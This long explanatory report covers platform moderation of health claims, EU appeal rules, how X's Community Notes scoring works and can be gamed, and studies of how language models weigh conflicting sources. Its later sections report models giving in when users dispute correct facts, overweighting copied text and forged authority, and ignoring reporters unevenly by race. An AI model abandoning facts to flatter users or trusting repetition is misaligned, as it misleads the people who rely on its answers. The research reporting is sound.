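Meta said in its defence that it did not itself judge whether health claims were true. Its staff were in much the same position as Goldman's novice, but with far less time. In January 2020 the WHO's website had a single page on the new disease, and people were already sharing advice to drink bleach. A company that trusted its own view of virology over the WHO's would probably have made more mistakes, and it would have had less right to make them. Some experts also told the Board that removals had substantially reduced COVID-19 misinformation on Meta's platforms, although outsiders could not check this without the company's data.

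Meta could defer to the WHO about medicine without deleting posts by people who disagreed with the WHO. Meta chose which authorities to ask, which claims to ask about and what to do with the answers. It could have left a disputed post online with a note that the WHO rejected the claim, much as Wikipedia's editors attribute a contested statement. It also kept relying on old answers, and by the end of 2022 it had not asked the health authorities again whether the 80 claims were still false and dangerous.

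Removing posts that disagree with an official body can also make its mistakes last longer. The WHO changed its position on airborne spread after scientists had publicly disputed it for more than a year. A social media ban would not have silenced those scientists, because they could publish in journals and talk to newspapers. A nurse or an engineer with the same evidence might have had no other way to publicize it. The case for removal is strongest for claims such as the bleach cure, which could kill someone the same day and had no serious expert defending it.

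### Notice, appeal and outside review

Trust and safety is the work of writing and enforcing a platform's rules and hearing appeals. In 2018 a group of campaigners and academics proposed the Santa Clara Principles as a minimum standard for this work. Under the principles, companies should publish how many posts and accounts they act against, tell each affected user which rule they broke, and offer an appeal to a person who had no part in the first decision. The group expanded the principles in 2021, among other things asking companies to disclose when a government was behind a removal. Several large companies endorsed the principles, but nobody could make them comply.

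Meta's Oversight Board began hearing cases in 2020. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its advice on policy does not. Tech Policy Press describes it as "quasi-independent", since Meta funds it. In January 2021 the Board told Facebook to restore a French post that described an anti-malarial drug combined with an antibiotic as a cure for COVID-19. Both drugs needed a prescription in France, and the Board found that Facebook had not shown how the post would cause imminent harm. Facebook restored the post but kept the rule it had used to remove it.

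In 2022 Meta asked its Oversight Board whether it should stop removing COVID-19 claims. In April 2023 the Board answered that Meta should continue for as long as the WHO's global emergency lasted, but should review each of the 80 claims with a wider range of experts, including dissenters. It also wanted Meta to keep a public record of changes to the list and to report governments' requests to review posts. The Board's members disagreed and described the opinion as a compromise. One difficulty was that Meta had all but ruled out different rules for different countries, although vaccines and reliable advice were much scarcer in poor countries than in rich ones.

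The WHO ended the emergency two weeks later. In June 2023, almost a year after asking its question, Meta dropped the rules in the United States and other countries that no longer treated the pandemic as an emergency, according to Engadget's *Meta rolls back COVID-19 misinformation rules in many countries*.

The European Union turned much of the voluntary standard into law with the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024. The EU wrote these rules for services that host other people's posts, so it is less clear how far they cover chatbots.

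- Article 17 requires a platform to give reasons when it removes or demotes a post or suspends an account. It must state the facts and the rule it applied, disclose any use of automation, and explain how to challenge the decision.
- Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Software alone may not decide the complaint.
- Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in a very complex case.

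People who report a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* confirms that they can do so when a platform rejects a report of illegal content. The outside bodies that handle these disputes cannot force a platform to obey, as Coimisiún na Meán's *Second Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement Body in Ireland certified* (2026) notes, but users can still go to court.

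### How often appeals succeed

In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users in the EU contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems. Platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million, according to European Commission figures cited in Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. The outside bodies handle far fewer cases. In the first half of 2025, they examined more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned 52% of the platforms' decisions, according to Stieffatre.

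One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, has grown quickly. It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). The centre issued over 10,000 decisions but could review the content itself in fewer than 3,000, according to Ireland's public broadcaster, RTÉ. In those cases, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

Hate speech accounts for much of that figure. Euronews (2026) reports that the Centre reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hateful, and overturned 70% of them. That implies it overturned roughly half of the other decisions it reviewed. The Centre's first report, from 2025, gave an overturn rate of more than three-quarters, but the Stanford Center for Internet and Society explains that the platforms had not always been wrong, because the Centre also ruled against platforms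 that had failed to send it the content.

The Centre's main difficulty is still missing content. When someone disputes an account suspension, the Centre asks for the last post the platform acted against, but in the vast majority of cases the platform cannot or will not supply it, according to Tech Policy Press. By August 2025 YouTube had sent nothing, and the Centre had decided only 29 of more than 340 eligible YouTube disputes. Meta carried out about half of the rulings against it that it responded to, or around 100, according to RTÉ. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, also name weak participation by platforms as a limit on the system, though some of them work for another dispute body and have an interest in its growth.

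### Mistakes that no appeal reaches

The share of appeals that succeed can differ widely from the share of removals that were mistakes. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts and 500 of the removals are mistakes. If 200 people appeal and 60 of them win, the platform reverses 30% of the decisions it reviews, but the other 440 mistakes stand. Meta had removed 27 million posts under its COVID-19 rules by July 2022 and restored 1.3 million of them, or about 5%, after appeals. The true share of mistakes may have been higher, because Meta reviewed appeals only when it had the staff and many people never appeal.

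Appeals work best for people who know that a platform has acted against them and have a reason to object, as someone whose post was removed usually does. Appeals work less well for readers who believe a false post, since they have no reason to report it, and for people who would have learned something from a post that was removed before they could see it.

An appeal also usually tests a decision against the platform's rule, and the rule may be wrong. In March 2021, a user who had posted that the virus was man-made could have received a clear explanation, a careful human review and a correct ruling that the post broke Facebook's rules. A dispute body that took the full 90 days would have answered only after Facebook had dropped the ban. The same limit applies to false posts that a platform allows. In the first half of 2025, platforms based 99% of their moderation decisions in the EU on their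 own terms rather than on reports of illegal content. If a false claim is legal and the terms permit it, a reader who reports it cannot show that it broke a rule.

Facebook did try to reach readers who had not complained. In April 2020 it announced messages for people who had liked, reacted to or commented on a harmful COVID-19 post that it later removed. At first these linked only to a general list of myths. From December they showed the post and explained why it was false. But Facebook could send these messages only about claims it had already recognised as false. When it announced in May 2021 that it was lifting the ban on the "man-made" claim, it did not mention restoring the posts it had removed or telling the people who had seen them disappear.

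## Community Notes: approval from people who usually disagree

Fact-checkers and health agencies judged posts on Facebook, but Twitter, which became X in 2023, asked its users to do the judging. In January 2021 it began an American pilot called Birdwatch, in which volunteers wrote short notes on misleading posts and rated one another's notes. The project's makers admired Wikipedia's speed and size but thought it had problems with trust and bias, according to Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*.

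At first a note needed 84% of its raters to call it helpful, so a political camp with enough volunteers could pass its own notes and block its opponents'. On 28 February 2022 Twitter replaced this rule with bridging, which ranks an item by the approval it wins from people who usually disagree. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares the periods before and after the change. Twitter later renamed the programme Community Notes. By October 2026 it had collected 3.13 million notes and 235 million ratings, according to *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026).

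### How the score works

Suppose a post says a city has closed half its polling stations, and a volunteer adds a note linking to the official list, which shows that it closed two. Other volunteers rate the note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X's software then tries to explain all the ratings on the site with one formula, which Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out while working at Twitter:

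predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The overall mean reflects how readily people approve notes in general, and the rater intercept reflects how generous this rater is. The rater factor is a number representing the rater's viewpoint. The software estimates it from past ratings, and raters aren't asked about their politics. The note factor shows which viewpoint the note appeals to. The formula predicts a higher rating if the two factors have the same sign and a lower one if they have opposite signs. The note intercept is the approval left over after accounting for raters' generosity and viewpoints. X normally shows a note only if this intercept reaches 0.40. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) confirms that this cutoff is still in use.

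In a simplified example, the overall mean is 0.3, every rater intercept is 0 and every rater factor is either +1 or −1. Ninety raters at +1 call note A helpful, and ten at −1 do not. Its average rating is 0.90, which would have passed the old 84% rule. To match the ratings, the formula must satisfy two equations:

- for the ninety, 0.3 + intercept + factor = 1
- for the ten, 0.3 + intercept − factor = 0

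Adding the two equations for note A gives 0.6 + 2 × intercept = 1, so the intercept is 0.20 and the note factor is 0.50, which means viewpoint explains much of the note's approval. Raters on both sides call note B helpful, so both of its equations equal 1, the note factor is 0 and the intercept is 0.70. The cutoff for the intercept is 0.40, so X shows only note B.

More support from the same side would not help note A. If 9,000 people at +1 approved it instead of 90, its intercept would still be 0.20. But if four of the ten people at −1 changed their minds, the average on that side would rise to 0.4 and the intercept to (1 + 0.4)/2 − 0.3 = 0.40, just enough. In this example, a note that everyone on one side approves needs approval from only 40% of the other.

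The real software estimates all the terms together and adds a penalty for large values. In the 2022 version, the penalty on intercepts was five times the penalty on factors, which pushed the software to attribute ratings to viewpoint before attributing them to the note itself. That version used one factor for each person, as the software still does. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes at X, say this factor typically corresponds to political orientation.

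### The rules around the score

New contributors have to rate other people's notes before they can write their own. They earn that right when their ratings match the notes' final status, and lose it if at least three of their latest five notes end up "Not Helpful". *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (2026) describes how any user has been able to request a note on a post since June 2024. Only writers with a good record see these requests.

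Besides a high intercept, a note needs at least four "Helpful" ratings from raters with positive factors and four from raters with negative ones. X's documentation, as revised in March 2025, also describes a wait of at least 30 minutes, and up to three hours if a second model predicts that the note will soon lose its status. X locks a note's status two weeks after it is written, so later ratings normally can't remove a note that turns out to be wrong.

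X publishes the code for Community Notes, and the ratings after a 48-hour delay, so outsiders can recalculate a note's score. Google has never given owners of demoted websites a similar way to check their rankings.

Volunteers can write notes saying that a post is "not misleading", but X has not shown such notes to ordinary readers since it changed its rules in 2022. Wack and Warren examined 29,294 posts that users had asked X's chatbot, Grok, to check in early 2026, and found 2,981 of these hidden notes. Community Notes therefore cannot reassure people who wrongly doubt a true post.

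### How accurate the notes are, and how late

Matthew Allen and colleagues examined notes about COVID-19 vaccines in 2024 and found 97% of them entirely accurate. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run Community Notes at X, cite this result in support of the programme in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. But the study covered only one subject, and good medical sources on it are easy to find.

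There is less evidence that bridging itself made the notes better. Bertani and colleagues asked ten people to judge 80 notes from before the 2022 change and 80 from after it. The later notes scored higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Twitter surveyed users to test whether notes changed minds. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes that passed the 84% rule. But Twitter used that survey to choose between algorithms, which tends to exaggerate the winner's effect. In a new survey of almost 16,000 people in April 2022, the reduction was 26%, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. In a separate experiment on the live site, people who saw notes were 25 to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts.

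Later studies of real posts found larger effects. Miller and colleagues cite one in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. But a note can't undo sharing that happened before it appeared. ISD, a research group that studies disinformation, reports a median delay of more than 15 hours in *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025). Bertani and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours, and a half-life of about six hours for reposts.

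Suppose the number of reposts a post has yet to receive halves every six hours. About 18% of its reposts would still be to come after 15 hours, and 5% after 26. A note that cuts later reposts by 46% would then prevent about 8% of all reposts if it appeared at 15 hours and 2% if it appeared at 26. Real posts don't fade so evenly, but how soon a note appears clearly matters a great deal. In July 2026 X's owner, Elon Musk, announced that the site would message users about updates to notes. This could reach people who had already seen a post, although Hutchinson (2026), in *X will DM users about Community Notes updates*, thought it appeared to replicate an existing procedure.

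Most notes never appear. Of the 1.85 million notes written by January 2025, 7.9% had "Helpful" status, 4.0% were "Not Helpful" and 88.1% were still undecided. The undecided share was again 88% in October 2026, according to DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*. About 13% of posts with at least one proposed note display one.

### Whose facts the notes use

Raters decide whether a note appears, but its facts usually come from outside sources. Notes that cite neutral, high-quality sources get higher scores, according to research cited in *Evidence Triangulation for Multimodal Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026). Many of those sources are professional fact-checkers. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Nadav Borenstein and colleagues in which notes on already documented falsehoods were twice as likely to cite fact-checking sources as other sources. Another study they cite found that notes were faster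 than professional fact-checks but tended to build on them for common subjects.

Renée DiResta, who studies election rumours, ran into the same dependence when she built an AI program to write notes on the 2026 American midterm elections. She explains in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that state and local government websites often block automated visitors, so her program had to wait for a reporter or fact-checker to repeat what an official had already published.

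X itself is another of the most-cited sources, because the correction to one post is often in another. The second post can be useful if it comes from the election office, but much less so if it repeats the first post's mistake.

### X's own software joins the crowd

Since September 2025 X has allowed AI programs to propose notes, which people then rate in the usual way. A year later X was showing 86% more notes a day. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 the company's own program, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those rated "Helpful". It also proposed the first note on 60% of the posts where another writer proposed one too.

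Readers could not easily tell that these notes came from X until its engineers published their paper and code. DiResta reports that six accounts running the program wrote 55% of all "Helpful" notes in September. X set up Community Notes partly to avoid deciding what counted as misinformation, but it now drafts most of the corrections that readers see. Miller and colleagues reply that the program follows the same limits as outside AI writers and that human raters still decide what appears. But outsiders have to pay for access to Grok and X's data, which X's engineers can use for free.

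Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones, but the figures suggest they also replaced some. If X showed 100 notes a day before AI writers arrived, it showed 186 a year later. X's own program accounted for 55% of notes, which leaves about 84 from other writers. That would be a fall of roughly a sixth, though the 86% increase and the 55% share cover slightly different dates. Writing was already concentrated, with 10% of contributors producing about 58% of notes, according to research cited in *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026).

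The program also chooses its notes by predicting whether raters will approve them. In June 2026 it drafted about 240,000 notes, submitted about 40,000 and had about 3,600 rated "Helpful". X trained one of its models on notes that people had found helpful. Another model deletes submitted notes that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but it could remove an accurate note on a divisive subject before many people have considered it.

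### Meta's version

Meta introduced its own notes in 2025 after dropping its American fact-checkers, and TikTok and Google have tried similar systems. Meta's *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, states that "Meta does not decide what gets rated or written – the community does", but Meta does decide how ratings turn into a published note. Like X, it looks for agreement between people with different views.

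*Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) collected the 6,519 notes that appeared on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the month before the 2026 midterms, using a data feed behind Meta's public dashboard. About a quarter were on American politics. Some notes corrected politicians, whose posts Meta's fact-checkers had not been allowed to rate. Many others offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking facts. People on both sides can find a note helpful even if it corrects nothing.

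According to Meta's Oversight Board, the company had promised to publish data comparable to X's. As of November 2026, it published only about 40 notes from the previous day, and its data feed left out notes that had failed, so outsiders cannot tell how many accurate notes Meta's system holds back.

### Manufactured agreement

Bridging makes it harder for one camp to win by numbers, but people still coordinate to influence the result. CJR, a journalism review based at Columbia University, found a Telegram channel that asked its subscribers to vote down a note on one of its own posts, which made an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and drugs.

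A group could also try to make support for a note look more diverse than it is. Selvam and colleagues tested this in simulations on past data and concluded that the core formula was vulnerable for a minority of notes. X has since added a check that compares a note's score with one based only on ratings that X requested. If the two differ too much, X doesn't show the note. The simulations left out several of X's other safeguards, so they don't show how often such attempts succeed on the real site.

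A few people can have a lot of influence even without coordinating. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) describes rerunning X's scoring with different sets of raters and reports that a tiny group of very active raters disproportionately affected notes' status.

### When the correct note divides people

During the 2026 mayoral election in Los Angeles, Musk and several right-wing influencers spread claims that the ballot count was rigged against the candidate Spencer Pratt. The Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement officials disputed the claims. People and AI programs submitted notes, but according to DiResta none passed the rating process.

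Note A in the worked example could have been one of those notes. Its intercept would be 0.20 whether it was true or false, because the formula has no term for accuracy. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) makes this criticism after analysing 1.9 million notes and data on political leanings in 13 countries. When one camp badly wants to believe a false claim, the other camp's correction will have difficulty getting approval from both.

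No one has established how many of the 88% of notes without a decision were correct notes that one side rejected. Among undecided notes in June 2026, 54% had fewer than the ten ratings a note needs in practice to reach "Helpful" status. Many of them failed because too few people looked at them, and some were probably wrong or unnecessary.

DiResta, who has rated notes since 2022, still supports the idea. She argues that among people who distrust institutions, crowd corrections can have a legitimacy that professional fact-checking lacks. Twitter's early surveys partly support her. Bridging raised the share of Republicans who found notes helpful by about ten percentage points over simpler methods, and the share of Democrats by about three. But nearly 80% of Democrats found the chosen notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans.

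This defence is weaker if people would also have accepted a correction from a central authority, and Martel and Rand found that fact-checkers' labels had some effect even on people who distrusted fact-checkers. ISD also warns that trust in notes might fall if they appeared more often on controversial posts. If so, people trust Community Notes partly because many of those posts don't get notes.

Agreement between opponents is still useful evidence. People from rival camps are less likely to share a political bias, so their approval counts for more than the same number of ratings from one camp. But they can share other mistakes. In March 2020, both sides might well have approved a note quoting the WHO's statement that COVID-19 was not airborne. Because so many notes never appear, the absence of one is almost no evidence of whether a post is true.

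The evidence also gets weaker if raters start guessing what others will say. In September 2022 Twitter began tying contributors' right to write notes to how often their ratings matched the final result. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of raters in the smaller camp then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who remained moved closer to the centre. Controversial subjects also received fewer notes than other subjects. Bertani and colleagues had found a similar narrowing after the switch to bridging in spring 2022, and took it as a sign that raters had become less partisan. But it is hard to tell from ratings alone whether people have become fairer or have learned which answer the system rewards.

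Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose judgements are consistent, after allowing for their usual leanings, instead of rewarding agreement. Raters who often disagree with the majority could still carry weight. In tests on past data, this method predicted new ratings better than X's did. It might keep dissenters involved, but the tests didn't check whether the notes were true.

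## How language models choose between conflicting sources

The developer of a language model usually has no rule to publish for how the model chooses between two conflicting documents, whereas X can publish the formula behind Community Notes. The model's tendency to favour one source over another comes from several stages of its training and use, and perhaps nobody chose it deliberately.

### Where a preference comes from

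*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that how often a fact appeared in the training text strongly predicted whether a model could recall it. Models also tend to favour the correct answer when their training text contains contradictory ones. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) suggests that unpredictable errors are harder to learn, but that models would still learn a coherent set of falsehoods. A government could produce such a set by making every ministry tell the same false story.

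After this first stage, people rate the model's answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) explains that raters rank four to nine answers to each prompt, and that the developer then adjusts the model to produce answers they would rank highly. If raters like answers that cite a health agency, the model will cite health agencies more often, even though no one wrote a rule about them. Raters also tend to like answers that agree with the user, which can teach a model to give in when a user disputes a fact.

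When someone asks a question, the search ranking determines which documents the model receives. The order of those documents can also affect which one the model favours. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that many models leaned towards one of two positions in the prompt, regardless of what the documents contained.

The developer can also write instructions that the model receives with every conversation, for example to rely on election offices for voting dates. Developers disclose only part of this process, so outsiders usually can't tell which stage produced a particular answer.

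A language model will favour some sources over others even without a list of trusted ones, though a developer could add a list of approved sites to its search step. Wikipedia keeps a list of source ratings, so an editor who thinks it misjudged the *Daily Mail* can find the newspaper's entry, read the debate and propose a new rating. A language model stores what it learned in billions of numbers called weights, which contain no entry for the *Daily Mail* that anyone could look up and correct.

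### The "Whose Facts Win?" experiment

Schuster and colleagues tested this with invented sources, which no list could have included. In one example, the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights gives the date of birth of a fictional woman, Sarah Kim, as 14 August 1987, while a social media user called @AthleticRecess3286 gives it as 15 October 1986. The model receives both records as tables and must choose a date. The answer isn't in its training data, and the two dates are equally plausible.

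The researchers built 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, buildings, events and other subjects. They tested 13 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. Each model saw a pair without source names and then with them. The measure of source preference is the change in an answer's probability:

source preference = P(answer A, with sources named) − P(answer A, without source names)

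If a model gives the registry's date a probability of 0.50 when the sources are unnamed and 0.60 when they are named, its preference for the registry is 0.10. Subtracting the first probability removes any bias towards a particular date. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders, so that a bias towards one position would not look like a preference for a source.

All 13 models favoured information with a named source over information marked as having no source. Overall, the models ranked governments first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 placed both governments and newspapers above both private individuals and social media users. Every model also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. The preference for larger newspapers disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figure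 as an article number, so the models were not simply reacting to a large number. Academic titles, age and sex had only weak effects.

Asking a model which source is more credible is not a reliable way to predict which one it will favour when they conflict. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model named one kind of source as more credible but favoured the other when their facts conflicted.

When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", seven of the 13 models almost never chose it, giving it an average probability below 4% with or without source names. The highest average was 59%, for Qwen2.5 32B without source names, and it fell to 46% with them. Without names, nothing in the prompt showed which date was correct, so declining was the right answer.

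The ranking is fairly reasonable, because a civil registry is a sensible place to look for a date of birth. But the models were responding to the kind of name each source had, and a registry under political control has the same kind of name as an honest one. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that institutions can be captured, and describe the models' ranking without recommending it.

### When a weak source repeats itself

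The models' ranking of sources did not hold when the lower-ranked source appeared twice. The researchers paired one government table with conflicting social media content in three ways and measured how much each shifted the models from their original preference.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift | Which claim the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two tables, each from a different user | 33.9 points | Social media |
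| One table naming both users | 6.2 points | Government |
| The same table twice, from one user | 30.0 points | Social media |

Two users who agreed had more than five times the effect on the models when each had a separate table than when they shared one, although the evidence was the same. A single user repeating a claim moved the models almost as far as two users did, even though repetition adds no evidence. A second source can raise an answer's probability from 80% to 94% only if it is independent, but these models responded mainly to seeing the text again. People also tend to double-count repeated evidence, which *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) calls correlation neglect.

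Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, ran a similar test with news reports and included two commercial models. They asked each model whether each of 80 false claims about invented people was true. When given no report, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source | Three differently worded reports |
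|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Copies had a large effect on the two small models, and the note about their shared origin made no significant difference to either. For the Gemini models, the rise in acceptance from one report to three was not statistically significant, though Flash already accepted nearly every claim after a single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the note best. It also rejected almost every claim when given only a table of the reports' original sources, which suggests that provenance can help a stronger model. But it accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently, and still accepted 36% when a note identified them as rewrites of one story.

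Copying is common in news. Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% of 200,000 English articles closely matched one from another outlet. Software can remove copies before they reach the model, but the researchers' text-matching program detected none of 200 articles that a language model had reworded. A second test, which looked for new names in each report, caught most of the rewrites but only 17% of real articles that drew on a shared source. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, where models give too much weight to several papers about the same clinical trial.

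Schuster and colleagues told their models that repetition should not influence the choice. This helped, but most models still did not return to their original ranking. They then retrained Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, to give the same answer when a table was repeated as the original model had given without the repetition. They used newspapers and private individuals as the sources in training, and governments and social media in testing.

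The retraining, combined with an instruction to assess the sources' credibility, cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points, in conflicts between a government and an unnamed source. The model's preference for the government fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, 72.5% of its original level. In conflicts between a government and social media, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%, from 33.2 to 7.2 points. This is only a partial fix, because the method is designed to preserve the model's existing ranking of sources. A model that learned to overrate a ministry from its training text will continue to do so.

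### From invented sources to current systems

The 13 models in the experiment were small or medium-sized by today's standards, and they had to answer without reasoning or searching first. In real conflicts, unlike in the artificial ones, one claim is usually more plausible than the other, and some sources know more about the subject, as NASA does about the Moon landings. The figures therefore can't show how often a current commercial chatbot would make the same mistakes.

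However, familiar names affect newer models. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) tested 12 models with 12 real sources and found a preference or an aversion in 110 of the 144 combinations. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones. For each of 10 sources, all the models that showed a preference or an aversion leaned the same way, which is another reason why a second chatbot's agreement may add little.

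The best models can judge a source well when they have enough information about it. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, gave seven models 324 scenarios, each with three decisions about whether to rely on a partner, check its work or help it. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios, compared with 56.5% to 81.5% for the other models. Claude Sonnet 5 chose to check the partner's work in 29 of 32 cases where checking was not worthwhile. But the scenarios described how the partners behaved and the consequences of each mistake, which a chatbot comparing two web pages rarely knows.

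Developers also have to decide how they want a model to handle conflicts. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that rewarding a model for following any document it receives teaches a different behavior from rewarding it for rejecting misleading ones. The paper lists how a system should decide what to treat as authoritative in a conflict as an open question.

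### Titles and statistics

Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, varied a source's authority separately from the quality of its evidence. Four models first rated 12 health claims on a seven-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Each model then received a counterargument attributed to one of four sources, ranging from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization. The evidence had four levels, from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial. The researchers numbered the authority and evidence levels from 1 to 4, then divided the change in rating by the product of the two.

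The models mostly resisted clearly false claims and shifted more on claims that exaggerated a real effect or allowed no exceptions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.26 on the clearly false claims and 0.73 on those that allowed no exceptions, compared with 0.11 and 0.25 for GPT-4o. When the evidence was weak, the models shifted more if the source was more authoritative. They had no way to check whether the World Health Organization had made the argument attributed to it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that anyone who controls the text can exploit this by attributing a claim to an authoritative source.

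Language models can give a source more weight for citing precise statistics, even when those statistics are impossible. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models workplace conversations in which four sources disagreed. In one conversation, most sources put a company's customer retention at about 82%, while an analyst with a sample of 2,400 put it at 49%, with a margin of error of 0.03 points. The margin for a sample that size would be about 2 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the margin looked suspicious but still estimated retention at 52 to 55%. Across all the tests, impossible statistics gave a source about 74% of the extra influence that valid ones did.

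All six models identified the impossible margin at least 95% of the time when they reviewed the claim alone. Giving them a specific checklist during the conversation was less useful. Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence on a scale from 0 (the model followed the other sources) to 1 (it adopted the analyst's figure). With the checklist, the analyst's influence on Claude Opus 4.5 fell by 0.39 when the statistics were impossible, but also by 0.18 when they were valid.

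### Warning a model about a reporter

A warning can also make a model discard good information. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) had models play a guessing game with two urns, one filled mostly with red chips and the other mostly with blue. A reporter draws a chip from one urn and announces its colour, telling the truth 80% of the time. The model doesn't know that figure, so it has to estimate the reporter's reliability before judging which urn the chip came from.

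Suppose 80% of the chips in each urn are its main colour. A report of "red" then has a probability of 0.68 if the chip came from the red urn and 0.32 if it came from the blue urn, so it should move even odds to about 2 to 1 in favour of the red urn. If the model estimates that the reporter is 50% reliable, both probabilities become 0.5 and the report should not change the odds. Arnold and colleagues treat an estimate of exactly 50% as declining to assess the reporter.

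At its low reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna declined to assess 34% of reporters described as Black and 13% of those described as white. When the researchers added the warning "Their reports are not always accurate," these shares rose to 72% and 37%, widening the gap from 21 to 35 percentage points. Luna's average reliability estimate for the reporters it still assessed fell only from 83% to 77%, so the warning's main effect was to make the model ignore more people. An instruction to treat the description as irrelevant made matters worse, with Luna declining to assess between 63% and 93% of every group.

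Other models behaved differently when there was no warning. Claude Opus 5 never declined, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined about three-quarters of reporters, whether they were described as Black or white. GPT-5.6 Terra, at its low setting, declined 47% of reporters described as white and 35% of those described as Black.

Showing the models a track record worked better than giving them an instruction. In a twelve-round version, the researchers scored the model's estimates and told it after each round whether the report had been true. Luna's estimate of the reporters' reliability rose from 51% to 76%, close to the correct 80%. By the last rounds, the racial gap was below 2 points in four of the five model set-ups tested. Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence, but a chatbot seldom finds out later whether a web page was right.

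### The user as a rival authority

A user who disputes an answer is also a source, but often offers no evidence. Models generally give more weight to a document's assertions than to a user's, according to *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026). Models also differ in how much they rely on what they learned in training. The paper's measure of this reliance averaged 77.1% for the GPT-4o family and 37.7% for the Llama family.

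Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, asked 14 models 210 questions and then objected to the answers, whether or not they were right, with lines such as "That's completely false." About 96% of the first answers to factual questions were correct. Across 32,340 replies, the models kept their claim 65% of the time, softened it 18% of the time, dropped it 15% of the time and replaced it with a different claim 1.5% of the time.

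GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, Qwen2.5 7B in about 1.8% and DeepSeek 7B in 40%. Size does not explain the difference between Qwen and DeepSeek, which are about the same size. These figures also cover requests for advice, where dropping a claim may be reasonable. An apology was a poor sign of a changed answer, because a third of replies contained one and 59% of those kept the original claim.

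Users can influence an AI system's answer without objecting to it. In Timoneda's experiment, scripted users revealed their views on a subject in conversation, asked six AI systems a question about it and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI judges scored the replies from 0 to 10. For abortion, the scale ran from always illegal (0) to always legal (10). For climate change, a 10 meant that the reply matched the scientific consensus.

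| System | Abortion: took no position | Abortion: lowest and highest average score across user groups | Climate: average score for strong sceptics | Climate: average score for users who strongly accepted the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 and 8.40 | 9.98 | 10.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Too few answers for most groups | 9.82 | 9.94 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 and 4.05 | 6.78 | 8.35 |
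| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 and 8.21 | 9.97 | 10.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 and 8.35 | 9.97 | 10.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | No answers | 9.47 | 10.00 |

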